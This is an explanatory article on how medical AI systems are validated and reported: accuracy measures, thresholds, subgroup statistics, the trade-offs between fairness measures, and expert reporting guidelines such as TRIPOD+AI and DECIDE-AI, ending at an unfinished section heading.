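# What should be reported when medical AI systems are validated: transparency, subgroup performance and professional oversight

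## How a medical AI system is tested and who reads the results

Medical AI systems are computer programs that learn patterns from images, patient records or medical text and help clinicians with diagnosis and treatment. Validation means running the finished system on patients' data and measuring how well it does its intended job. The developer, a university group or the hospital that wants to use the system may do this. The testers usually compare the system's output with a reference standard, the diagnosis or outcome that counts as the right answer, such as a biopsy result. They then report their findings, and people who had no part in the test have to decide from that report whether to trust the system.

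### Three kinds of system

Some systems read images. Transpara, a neural network from ScreenPoint Medical, examines mammograms (breast X-rays) and scores each examination from 1 to 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how radiologists used it in MASAI, a large Swedish screening trial. One radiologist there read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

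Other systems are built into the electronic patient record and calculate a patient's risk. The Epic Sepsis Model estimates which patients are about to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It gives every adult in the emergency department or on the wards a score between 0 and 100, updated every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by Epic Systems, the model's developer, that 731 US hospitals were using the second version by August 2025.

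The newest kind is the language model that answers clinical questions. A doctor types a question into OpenEvidence and gets a written answer with references, as *Promise or Precaution* explains. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. About half of the questions were about clinical decisions, especially treatment, and doctors often asked about fields outside their own specialty. A written answer is harder to score than a mammogram reading because there is no test like a biopsy to confirm whether the advice was good. The measures below therefore suit image readers and risk scores much better than they suit language models.

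### What the numbers mean

Suppose a system examines 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, and flags some of them.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 810 of 900, also 90%. A clinician looking at a flag needs to know how likely it is that this patient is ill. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, which in the table is 90 of 180. Half of this system's flags are therefore wrong, even though its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

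The positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is, as *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* notes for heart patients. In a clinic where only 20 patients in 1,000 have the disease, the same system would flag 18 of them along with 98 healthy people, and the value would fall to about 16%. The same effect appeared when Wong and colleagues set the sepsis alarm to catch 60% of cases at each of four health systems. Specificity was higher at MetroHealth in Cleveland (96%) than at Oregon Health & Science University (88%), but a smaller share of Cleveland's flags were correct (20% against 26%). This was because 1.8% of the patients in the Cleveland analysis had sepsis, compared with 6.4% of those in Oregon.

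All of these figures depend on the threshold, the score above which the system raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but also sets off more false alarms. To catch 60% of cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 at the University of Michigan and at 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected.

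The choice of threshold is a medical question, according to Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Experts often recommend advanced surgery when that probability is at least 10%. Using this threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumor operated on. Clinicians from different countries put the acceptable threshold anywhere from 5% to 40%.

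The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the system scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so it does not depend on a threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. In 72,900 of them (90 × 810), the system flagged only the sick patient, which is the right order. In 900 pairs (10 × 90), it flagged only the healthy patient, which is the wrong order. In the other 16,200 pairs, both patients fall on the same side of the threshold, so the table doesn't show which one scored higher. The AUROC could therefore be anything from 0.81 to 0.99, which is why a report needs both the AUROC and the results at the threshold that clinicians will use.

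The AUROC depends only on how patients are ranked, so it can miss serious errors in the predicted risks themselves. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, although a woman who almost certainly had cancer would then appear to have a risk below 1%. This error would show up in a check of calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. For example, among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 in 100 should turn out to have the disease. The crudest check divides the number of actual cases by the sum of the predicted risks. If the predicted risks of the 1,000 patients in the table added up to 200, the 100 actual cases would give a ratio of 0.5, meaning that the system overstated risk twofold on average.

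Van Calster and colleagues argue that good discrimination and calibration do not show that a system is worth using, because neither accounts for how much worse a missed tumor is than a needless operation. They recommend adding a measure that does, such as net benefit. At a threshold of 10%, nine false alarms count as much as one true alarm. The 90 false alarms in the table therefore cancel out 10 of the 90 true alarms, leaving a net benefit of 80 per 1,000 patients. Operating on everybody would find all 100 cases but lead to 900 needless operations, for a net benefit of zero.

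### From development data to everyday use

Developers train a system on data from past patients and first test it internally, on other patients from the same source. External validation, which is harder to pass, uses patients from a place or period that supplied no data for building the system. ADNEX's developers, for instance, used data from 5,909 patients from 1999 to 2012, and a later team tested the model on 894 women who joined its study between 2015 and 2019.

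Both of these tests usually run on stored data. A hospital can then run the system silently on live patients, hiding its output from the people treating them. This reveals problems that stored data would not, such as laboratory results that arrive too late for the calculation or more alerts than anyone can handle. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* treats this as a separate test for that reason. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how a team in Britain's National Health Service tried out a system for prioritizing chest X-rays in this "shadow mode" and reviewed the output afterward. A silent test cannot show whether the system helps anyone, because nobody acts on the output.

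In early clinical use, clinicians see the system's output for the first time, and patients' care may change as a result. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) compares this stage with the first two phases of drug testing, which come before the large trials of whether a drug works. The studies are small, and safety is the first priority. Researchers also observe how people work with the system, since the same software can perform well with one group of users and badly with another.

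A randomized trial then compares care with the system and care without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the MASAI trial, which assigned 105,934 women either to screening with Transpara or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The main outcome was interval cancer, meaning breast cancer found after a screening that did not detect it and before the next one is due. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI, and it did, since the ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). That interval includes 1, so the trial does not establish that the software reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was higher with the software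 (80.5% versus 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These figures describe the accuracy of radiologists working with the software, not of the software alone.

Monitoring continues after that, because patients, medical practice and the software itself all change. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 and reports that the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening and the older one to 87.1%, with practically no difference for interval cancers. Using a system can also distort measurements of its performance. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken cultures and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to take those steps, and so help to create the case it appears to have predicted.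 Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but sepsis rates at the four health systems held steady after the new version of the sepsis system was introduced, which makes a large distortion less likely.

Few systems go through all of these stages in order. Epic released its second sepsis model in 2022, and it was in hundreds of hospitals before Wong and colleagues published the first external validation across several health systems. Not all kinds of system need the same sequence, and *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* warns against applying a single one to tools as different as image software and AI agents.

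### Who reads a validation report

Researchers and other readers of a journal need to know which patients the testers left out to judge whether the results follow from the test. The model in the sepsis study cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before one was available. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting those patients as missed would lower sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

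A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a device for a stated purpose. It needs evidence on that purpose, the intended patients and the ways the device can fail. A hospital buyer is more narrowly concerned with whether the system will work on the hospital's own patients and whether staff can cope with it. With the sepsis model, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. Because results varied so much between sites, Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to do local validation, a test on their own patients.

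Clinicians need to know what a flag means for their patient and whether following it is likely to help. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, offer a set of checks and apply it to a study of more than 14,000 patients with septic shock. The study's model recommended when to start the drug vasopressin, and its developers projected that following it would cut the odds of death by 19%. The projection came from old records, and nobody had treated a patient on the model's advice. The simple rules used for comparison also started the drug later than current evidence favors. Earlier randomized trials of this class of drug had found only weak evidence of any effect on deaths. Murray and colleagues conclude that the projected benefit calls for caution.

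Patients have the most at stake, but they usually have less time for statistics than other readers. They need a plain account of whether the test included people like them, how often the system is wrong, and whether a clinician checks its output.

These readers do not all see the same documents. A journal paper gives the methods and results at length, and anyone can read it unless it is behind a paywall. A registered protocol is the plan that a research team files in a public database, ideally before the study begins. MASAI is registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, so readers can compare the outcomes the team planned to measure with the ones it published. An FDA summary is the public document on the evidence for a device that the agency has cleared or approved. The agency sees the company's full submission, much of which stays confidential. Software without FDA review has no such summary. A model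 card is a short standard summary of a system's purpose, data, performance and limits. The developer writes it and decides whether to publish it or show it only to customers, but a hospital can require fuller information before buying.

### Performance, fairness and transparency

A system that performs well overall may still perform badly for some patients. If half of the 100 sick patients in the table were women, the system could catch all 50 men but only 40 of the women and still have a sensitivity of 90%. A system is fair in this sense if its subgroup performance, meaning its results for each group of patients measured separately, is equal across groups. A system that misses half of the cases in every group meets that standard but is too inaccurate to be useful.

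Transparency concerns how an AI system is reported, not the system itself. Wong and colleagues addressed performance, fairness and transparency separately. For performance, they reported an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 at the four health systems. For fairness, they compared patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that differences in AUROC mostly followed how common sepsis was in each group. This is somewhat reassuring, but an AUROC for each group does not show whether a single threshold misses more patients in one group than in another. For transparency, they followed TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline in which experts have agreed a checklist of what a paper should state. A team could complete every item on such a checklist for a dangerous system. If a company sold an excellent system but published nothing about it, a hospital could not tell it from a bad one.

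## What an overall score can hide: the statistics of subgroup reporting

### The lowest sensitivity that an overall figure allows

The system that caught all 50 sick men but only 40 of the 50 sick women has an overall sensitivity of 90%, which is a weighted average of 100% for men and 80% for women. Each group's weight is its share of the patients with the disease, so the smaller a group is, the less a poor result in that group lowers the overall score.

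The worst possible result is easy to work out. Call the overall sensitivity S and the group's share of the sick patients x. The system misses a fraction 1 − S of all sick patients. The worst case for the group is that every missed patient belongs to it, while the system finds everyone else. The group's sensitivity is then

Smin = 1 − (1 − S)/x

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) applied this formula to Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial program that reads chest X-rays. They collected 64 sensitivity figures for it from 27 studies, which averaged 84%. Women made up 47% of the patients on average, so the lowest possible sensitivity for women is 1 − 0.16/0.47, or 66%. The program could therefore miss about a third of the sick women and still score 84% overall.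 Asian patients typically made up 14% of patients in the datasets that recorded ethnicity. For a group of that size, the lowest possible sensitivity is zero, because the 16% of sick patients whom the program misses could include every sick patient in the group.

These figures are limits, not estimates, and Walston and colleagues stress that they do not dispute the published results. The program is unlikely to detect every sick man. If it detected 94% of them, its sensitivity for women would be about 73%.

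Their choice of x is also flawed, because they used the group's share of all patients in the study instead of its share of the patients with the disease. The two can differ a great deal. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) describes a tuberculosis screening program in Uganda in which women made up 55% of the people screened but only 24% of those who tested positive. If a system had an overall sensitivity of 84% there, the lower limit for women would be 71% when calculated from their share of all patients, but 34% when calculated from their share of patients with the disease. Readers can only do this calculation properly if the report gives the number of patients with the disease in each group.

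Testing more patients does not reveal a small group's high failure rate if the testers still publish only the overall figure. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), a paper on audits of AI systems in general, gives the example of a system that fails in 15% of cases from a small group and 2% of all other cases, when the maximum allowed failure rate is 5%. If the group supplies 1% of cases, the overall failure rate is only 2.1%. The system would pass an audit of 400 cases 85% of the time and an audit of 1,600 practically every time, because the larger audit measures the overall rate more precisely and that rate really is below the limit. An audit that sampled cases in proportion to the population would need 31,200 of them to check the small group properly.

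### How many patients a subgroup figure needs

Suppose a system finds 18 of 20 sick women. The observed sensitivity is 90%, but with another 20 sick women it might have been 80% or 100%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of values for the true sensitivity that fit the data. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value.

The simplest interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed proportion and n is the number of patients. For 18 of 20 this gives 77% to 103%, but a proportion cannot exceed 100%. For 20 of 20 it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the system never misses. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* that this interval is unreliable for small samples and for proportions near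 0 or 1.

The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids both faults. It tries out each possible true sensitivity and keeps those for which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors. With z = 1.96, the two ends of the interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 18 of 20, this gives about 70% to 97%. For 180 of 200, also an observed sensitivity of 90%, it gives about 85% to 93%. The interval is only about three times narrower with ten times as many patients, because its width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients. For 20 of 20, the interval is 84% to 100%.

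In these formulas, n counts only the patients with the disease, because sensitivity is calculated from them alone. A large group can therefore still give an imprecise estimate of sensitivity if few of its patients have the disease. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested a model that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. Their test set included 711 images from patients with a body mass index above 40. They could estimate the model's accuracy in this group to within 3 percentage points, but its sensitivity only to within 8.

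Researchers can reverse the calculation to find the sample size they need. Whittle and colleagues suggest aiming for a confidence interval no more than 10 percentage points wide. If the expected sensitivity is 90%, that requires 139 patients with the disease (0.9 × 0.1/(0.1/3.92)²). Dividing by the prevalence gives the total number of patients. For software that detects tuberculosis, Walston and colleagues assumed a prevalence of 10% and calculated that researchers would need about 1,400 patients of each sex, including 139 with the disease. One study they cite, from Lesotho and South Africa, had 1,232 patients of both sexes combined. The required total rises steeply when the disease is rare. For a dataset of 3,047 patients in which about 0.2% had tuberculosis, they calculated that researchers would need more than 85,000 patients of each sex.

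By this standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets that Walston and colleagues examined may be too small to compare men and women. They offer the calculation as an illustration, and a different target width would change the count. The standard is also lenient for judging fairness, because 139 patients are enough to estimate each sex's sensitivity only to within about 5 points, which isn't precise enough to detect a 5-point gap between them.

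For that purpose, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula. With two groups of equal size and sensitivities s₁ and s₂, the number of sick patients needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)) / (s₁ − s₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. Detecting a gap between sensitivities of 90% and 85% requires 683 sick patients per group. At 10% prevalence, that means more than 6,800 patients per group, almost five times the tuberculosis figure. A gap of 10 points, between 90% and 80%, requires about 200 sick patients per group.

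Few validation studies are that large, and a sample that is adequate overall can include very few people from some groups. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* gives the example of a model for acute kidney injury. A standard calculation recommends at least 511 patients to develop the model, and a random sample of that size would include about 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian patients, only some of whom would have the injury. Singh and colleagues recommend sampling each group separately instead, so that a study can recruit more people from small groups than a random sample would include.

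A small study that finds no significant gap between subgroups has shown very little. *Diagnostic accuracy of three computer-aided detection systems for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis* reports somewhat lower AUROCs for women and for people with HIV, but the confidence intervals overlap, which leaves open whether the programs work equally well for these patients. Intervals can overlap even when a gap is statistically significant. If a system finds 450 of 500 sick men and 425 of 500 sick women, the intervals for the detection rates are 87% to 92% and 82% to 88%. Yet the interval for the 5-point difference is about 1 to 9 points, which excludes zero. A report that compares groups should therefore give an interval for the difference itself.

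Singh and colleagues point out that a developer who wants to show that a system is fair has to reverse the usual test. The developer starts by assuming that the gap between subgroups is larger than some tolerable limit, and must collect enough data to reject that assumption. A developer therefore cannot pass simply by testing too few people.

A group large enough for a useful estimate of sensitivity may still be too small for a check of calibration. Whittle and colleagues calculated sample sizes for a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate. A precise estimate of sensitivity at a 30% threshold needed 413 patients, while a precise estimate of the calibration slope, which shows whether predicted risks are too extreme or too cautious, needed 949.

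### Why fairness measures conflict

Even with unlimited data, a report could not show that a system treats two groups equally on every measure. For example, a system might have a sensitivity and specificity of 90% in both groups, while the disease is four times as common in one of them.

| | Sick patients per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
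| Prevalence 20% | 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| Prevalence 5% | 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |

The error rates are the same in both groups, but about two-thirds of flags are correct in one group and only about one-third in the other. Whether the system is considered fair therefore depends on whether fairness is judged by error rates or by how often a flag is correct.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this conflict is unavoidable. She was studying COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The program's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races. Both were right. For any yes-or-no classification, the false positive rate (FPR,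 which is 1 minus specificity) depends on the prevalence p, the positive predictive value (PPV) and the sensitivity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

If a model has the same sensitivity and positive predictive value in two groups with different prevalence, its false positive rates in those groups must differ. In the table, raising the low-prevalence group's predictive value to 69% without losing sensitivity would require cutting its false positive rate from 10% to 2.1%. Healthy people in the high-prevalence group would then be almost five times as likely to get a false alarm as healthy people in the low-prevalence group.

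*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for systems that output a probability. It considers three conditions: the scores are calibrated in each group, the average score for sick patients is the same in both groups, and the average score for healthy patients is the same in both groups. No system can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same prevalence.

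A short calculation shows why. Suppose sick patients have an average score of a in both groups, and healthy patients have an average of b. In a group with prevalence p, the overall average is pa + (1 − p)b. Calibration requires this to equal p, which gives p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − a). Since a and b are the same in both groups, p must be too, unless prediction is perfect (a = 1 and b = 0). If sick patients average 0.6 and healthy patients 0.1, the average score in a group with 20% prevalence is 20%, which matches the prevalence. In a group with 5% prevalence, the average is 12.5%, two and a half times the true rate. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the prevalences are nearly equal.

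Both results hold for human judgment as well as software, but they rule out less than people sometimes suppose. A system can have equal sensitivity and specificity in every group, as the table shows. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes that the conflict Chouldechova identified disappears if a system never produces false positives, even if it misses some cases. Differences in prevalence also don't explain every gap between groups. If prevalence is 12% in one group and 10% in another, a system with equal sensitivity and equal predictive value in both could have false positive rates of 10% and 8%. A developer who found rates of 10% and 3% would have to look for another explanation.

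The mathematics also doesn't determine which measure should be equal. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly make no recommendation, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* suggests that predictive value tends to matter more to the person making the decision, and error rates to the person it affects. In medicine, these people are usually the clinician and the patient. A report can serve both by giving sensitivity, specificity and prevalence for each group, since readers can calculate predictive values from these figures.

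The Ugandan screening program faced this conflict. It used qXR, software that scores chest X-rays from 0 to 1, and offered a sputum test to people who scored above a threshold. Sung and colleagues report that 1.2% of the men and 0.3% of the women had a positive sputum test, so a man with a score of 0.52 and a woman with a score of 0.81 were about equally likely to have tuberculosis. With a single threshold, the program would test some women at lower risk than some men it turned away. With separate thresholds of 0.52 for men and 0.81 for women, a woman with tuberculosis and a score of 0.7 would not be tested, although a man with the same score would be.

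Sung and colleagues favor thresholds that vary with age and sex. These raised estimated sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity. Thresholds that varied only by sex raised it to 75.9%, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Using them would therefore have changed who got tested more than how many cases the program found.

### Gaps that come from the mix of cases

Software can have a lower sensitivity in one group even if it detects comparable cases equally well in every group. For example, a program might find 95% of advanced tumors and 60% of early ones, in both men and women. If 80% of the men's tumors are advanced but only 40% of the women's are, its sensitivity will be 88% in men and 74% in women. The whole gap comes from case mix, the proportion of mild and severe cases in each group.

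Doctors have known about this problem since the 1970s. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that most diseases range from clearly absent to clearly present, and that tests go wrong mainly on people near the dividing line, so a group with many borderline cases will have more errors. Its example is an imaginary test for bacterial infection. The test's sensitivity and specificity are both 97% in a study of obviously infected hospital patients and unrelated controls, but 72% and 92% in the general population. If 10% of a family doctor's patients have the infection, the hospital figures imply that 78% of positive results are correct, while the population figures imply only 50%.

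Subgroups can also differ among patients who don't have the disease. In Uganda, people over and under 40 had tuberculosis at almost the same rate, but 26% of the older group had an X-ray score of at least 0.1, compared with 9% of the younger group. Sung and colleagues attribute this to other lung conditions, including undiagnosed past tuberculosis. At a threshold of 0.1, the software would raise far more false alarms among older people.

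*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model, one that gives every patient exactly the right risk, will generally perform differently across groups. Suppose half the patients in one group have a risk of 95% and half a risk of 5%, while in another group the risks are 70% and 30%. Both groups have a prevalence of 50%. A model that predicts these risks correctly and flags everyone above 50% will have a sensitivity of 95% in the first group and 70% in the second. Narrowing the gap without making the model worse for somebody requires collecting better information about the patients who are hard to predict.

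Pfohl and colleagues recommend publishing a weighted comparison beside the unweighted one. In the tumor example, the analyst would give men with early tumors more weight until the men had the same mix of stages as the women. The men's sensitivity would then fall from 88% to 74%, closing the gap. If a gap remained after weighting, stage could not fully explain the original difference.

Pfohl and colleagues describe the limits of this method. A gap can also vanish after weighting when the model is bad. If developers had too few early tumors to learn from, the program would miss many of them in both sexes, and weighting by stage would make the resulting gap seem to come from the patients rather than the program. The method also relies on the recorded diagnoses. If doctors overlook a disease more often in one group, those missed cases count as healthy in the test data, and no reweighting of that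 data will reveal the error without outside knowledge of how it arose.

Even when case mix completely explains the gap, the program in the example still misses 26% of the women's tumors and 12% of the men's. A hospital needs the unadjusted figures to know whose tumors the program is more likely to miss, and the adjusted figures to decide what to do about it.

### Many groups and combined groups

The more groups a study compares, the more likely it is to find a gap by chance. If a system works equally well for everyone, each comparison at the usual 5% significance level has a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

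The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a gap counts as significant only if chance would produce one that large less than 0.25% of the time. Detecting the difference between 90% and 85% would then take about 1,300 sick patients in each group instead of 683. Researchers who apply the correction to a small study will miss most of the real gaps.

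Single-number summaries of unfairness, such as the gap between the best and worst groups, can mislead in the same way. If a system has a true sensitivity of 90% in each of ten groups and is tested on 20 sick patients from each, the best and worst groups will differ by about 20 points on average by chance alone. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that all the common summaries they examined exaggerate differences between groups, especially when some groups are small. For the variance between groups, they showed that the excess equals the average sampling variance of the groups' results, and they proposed a corrected measure that subtracts it. On a real income dataset, the usual measures showed significant differences between groups, but the corrected measure did not.

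Combining characteristics such as sex and age makes small subgroups even smaller, but reporting each characteristic separately can hide gaps in performance. Suppose a system finds all the sick younger women and older men, but only 80% of the sick older women and younger men. If the four groups contain equal numbers of sick patients, sensitivity is 90% for women, men, older patients and younger patients, so separate tables for sex and age would show no gap. But a study that divided its patients by two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups would have 40 combined groups, and 200 sick patients would leave an average of five in each.

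One way around this is to borrow information from related groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes a statistical model that estimates performance for all the combined groups together instead of one at a time. In tests on two public datasets and on partly artificial data, it was considerably more accurate than separate calculations, especially for small groups. Borrowing works best when the groups follow a common pattern. A model that assumed age has the same effect in both sexes would miss the problem in the example above, so the method includes a check of whether the assumed pattern fits the data.

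Demographic groups may also be the wrong ones to compare. Bissoto and colleagues used a clustering program to sort chest X-rays into groups and found larger performance gaps between these groups than between demographic ones. Part of the difference arose because the clustering used the model's predictions. Many of the clusters reflected how staff had taken the image, such as from the front or the side.

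### Whether to publish figures for small groups

This uncertainty gives researchers a reasonable argument for leaving small groups out. A sensitivity based on 20 patients may be far from the truth, and a reader may remember the figure and forget the interval. A misleading result could lead a hospital to reject a system that works well or to overlook a real danger. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* encourages researchers to check performance in key groups "especially when sample sizes are large enough."

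But without a figure for a group, readers have only the overall score, which may be even less informative about that group. If overall sensitivity is 84% and the group makes up 14% of the sick patients, the group's sensitivity could be anything from 0 to 100%. Finding the disease in 18 of 20 sick patients from the group narrows this to between 70% and 97%. Lum and colleagues add that dropping small groups from the analysis can further marginalize already disadvantaged people. It is better to publish the figure with its interval and the counts behind it, and to say when the interval is too wide to support a conclusion.

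Choosing the groups before seeing the results guards against false alarms and selective reporting. Researchers who see the results first can make a performance gap appear or disappear by moving an age boundary from 65 to 60. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Krones and colleagues, 2021) argues that many such choices affect the results, and that documenting them better would help readers interpret an evaluation. Researchers can name a few important groups in the study protocol, give the reason for each, and report the results for all of them whatever the outcome. Gaps found in other groups are still worth publishing as leads for later studies to test.

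Pooling studies can give a more precise estimate for a subgroup that is small in each one. If a system finds 18 of 20 sick women in each of ten studies, it has found 180 of 200 overall, and the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity narrows from 70–97% to 85–93%. The tuberculosis datasets that Walston and colleagues judged too small could still contribute to such an estimate. But each study would have to publish the number of sick patients in the subgroup and the number the system found, because percentages alone cannot be combined properly.

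The studies must also have tested the same thing, so results from different thresholds or software versions should not be averaged together. When patients differ between hospitals, the analysis has to allow for real variation in results as well as chance.

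## What expert reporting guidelines ask for

Reporting guidelines are meant to get authors to publish the same details in a form other researchers can use. Each checklist sets a minimum, and most come with a longer document that explains the items and gives examples.

### How experts agree on a checklist

Most of the influential guidelines come from a Delphi process, in which experts fill in a questionnaire separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then fill in a revised version. Kolbinger, Veldhuizen and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting guidelines in medical artificial intelligence*, say most researchers consider this the best method for reaching sound agreement. Because the experts answer separately, a few prominent ones cannot dominate the discussion.

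DECIDE-AI, a guideline for the first small studies in which a system influences real care, shows how experts develop these guidelines. Vasey and colleagues reviewed the literature and drew up 54 candidate items. They then recruited experts from 20 kinds of background, including clinicians, engineers, regulators, hospital managers and patients. In the first round, 123 people rated each item from 1 to 9, with 7 or more meaning critical, and wrote almost 44,000 words in answer to open questions. Two researchers sorted these answers into 109 themes to find out what the list had missed. The team dropped two items on health economics, the only ones with a median score below 7, and added nine new ones. After merging and splitting some items, the team put 53 into the second round, which 138 people completed.

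Sixteen people then met online over three days in June 2021 and voted anonymously on each item, which needed 80% of the votes to pass. The resulting list had 27 items, 17 specific to AI and 10 that would suit almost any medical study. Another 16 experts commented on whether the draft was clear and practical, and the team adjusted the wording. In all, 151 experts from 18 countries took part.

A high voting threshold keeps out subjects that experts consider important but do not know how to measure. DECIDE-AI has no item on whether clinicians trust the system because there is no accepted way to measure trust in clinical AI, even though trust affects how often clinicians follow the system's advice. It also omits interpretability, or how well users can understand the reasons for an output, partly for the same reason. Vasey and colleagues acknowledge that consensus methods tend to be conservative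 and say both subjects need more research.

An item's wording and the organizers' judgment also affect whether it enters a guideline. In *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) report that an item on poor-quality input data won 77% of the votes, short of the 80% it needed. The group rewrote it, and 97% supported it in a second vote. In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a guideline for prediction models, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) report that an item on involving patients in research got 69% support in a survey with a threshold of 70%. The steering group kept it for discussion anyway, and it is now item 19.

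### Guidelines for tests on patients' data

TRIPOD+AI covers studies that develop or test a prediction model, whether the model uses machine learning or older statistical methods. It has 27 main items and replaces a checklist from 2015. Collins and colleagues prefer the word "evaluation" to "validation", which in machine learning can also mean adjusting a model during development. They add that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model." A model that performs well in one group of patients may not perform well in another.

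The main addition is fairness, which appears throughout the checklist. Authors should describe known health inequalities between social groups, explain how representative their data are, and give results for key subgroups. They should also state whether they assessed the outcome the same way in every group. This can alert readers to groups in which doctors overlook the disease more often. For example, if fewer women than men had the confirmatory test, readers have reason to doubt the sensitivity reported for women.

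TRIPOD+AI also asks authors to justify their sample size and to compare the test patients with those in the development data. But its item on how authors chose the threshold applies only to studies that develop a model, so a team testing a finished product can follow the checklist without explaining how the threshold was chosen.

STARD-AI, published in 2025, covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, which compare a system's output with a reference standard. It keeps the core of the older STARD checklist. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* lists the main additions, which cover the source of the data, the labeling and processing of images, any testing on outside data, and fairness. A program that looks for tuberculosis on X-rays falls under STARD-AI, and one that predicts sepsis falls under TRIPOD+AI. Many systems could fall under either, because TRIPOD+AI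 also covers models that estimate the probability that a patient already has a disease.

CLAIM applies to AI studies of any kind of medical image, so it overlaps with both. It has 44 items, according to *Diagnostic accuracy of ovarian cancer using convolutional neural network*. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* highlights three of its main topics: where the data came from, how the reference standard (the right answer) was defined, and how the test was designed. Defining the reference standard is especially important in imaging, where the standard may be a biopsy or only one radiologist's opinion.

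### Guidelines for use in patient care

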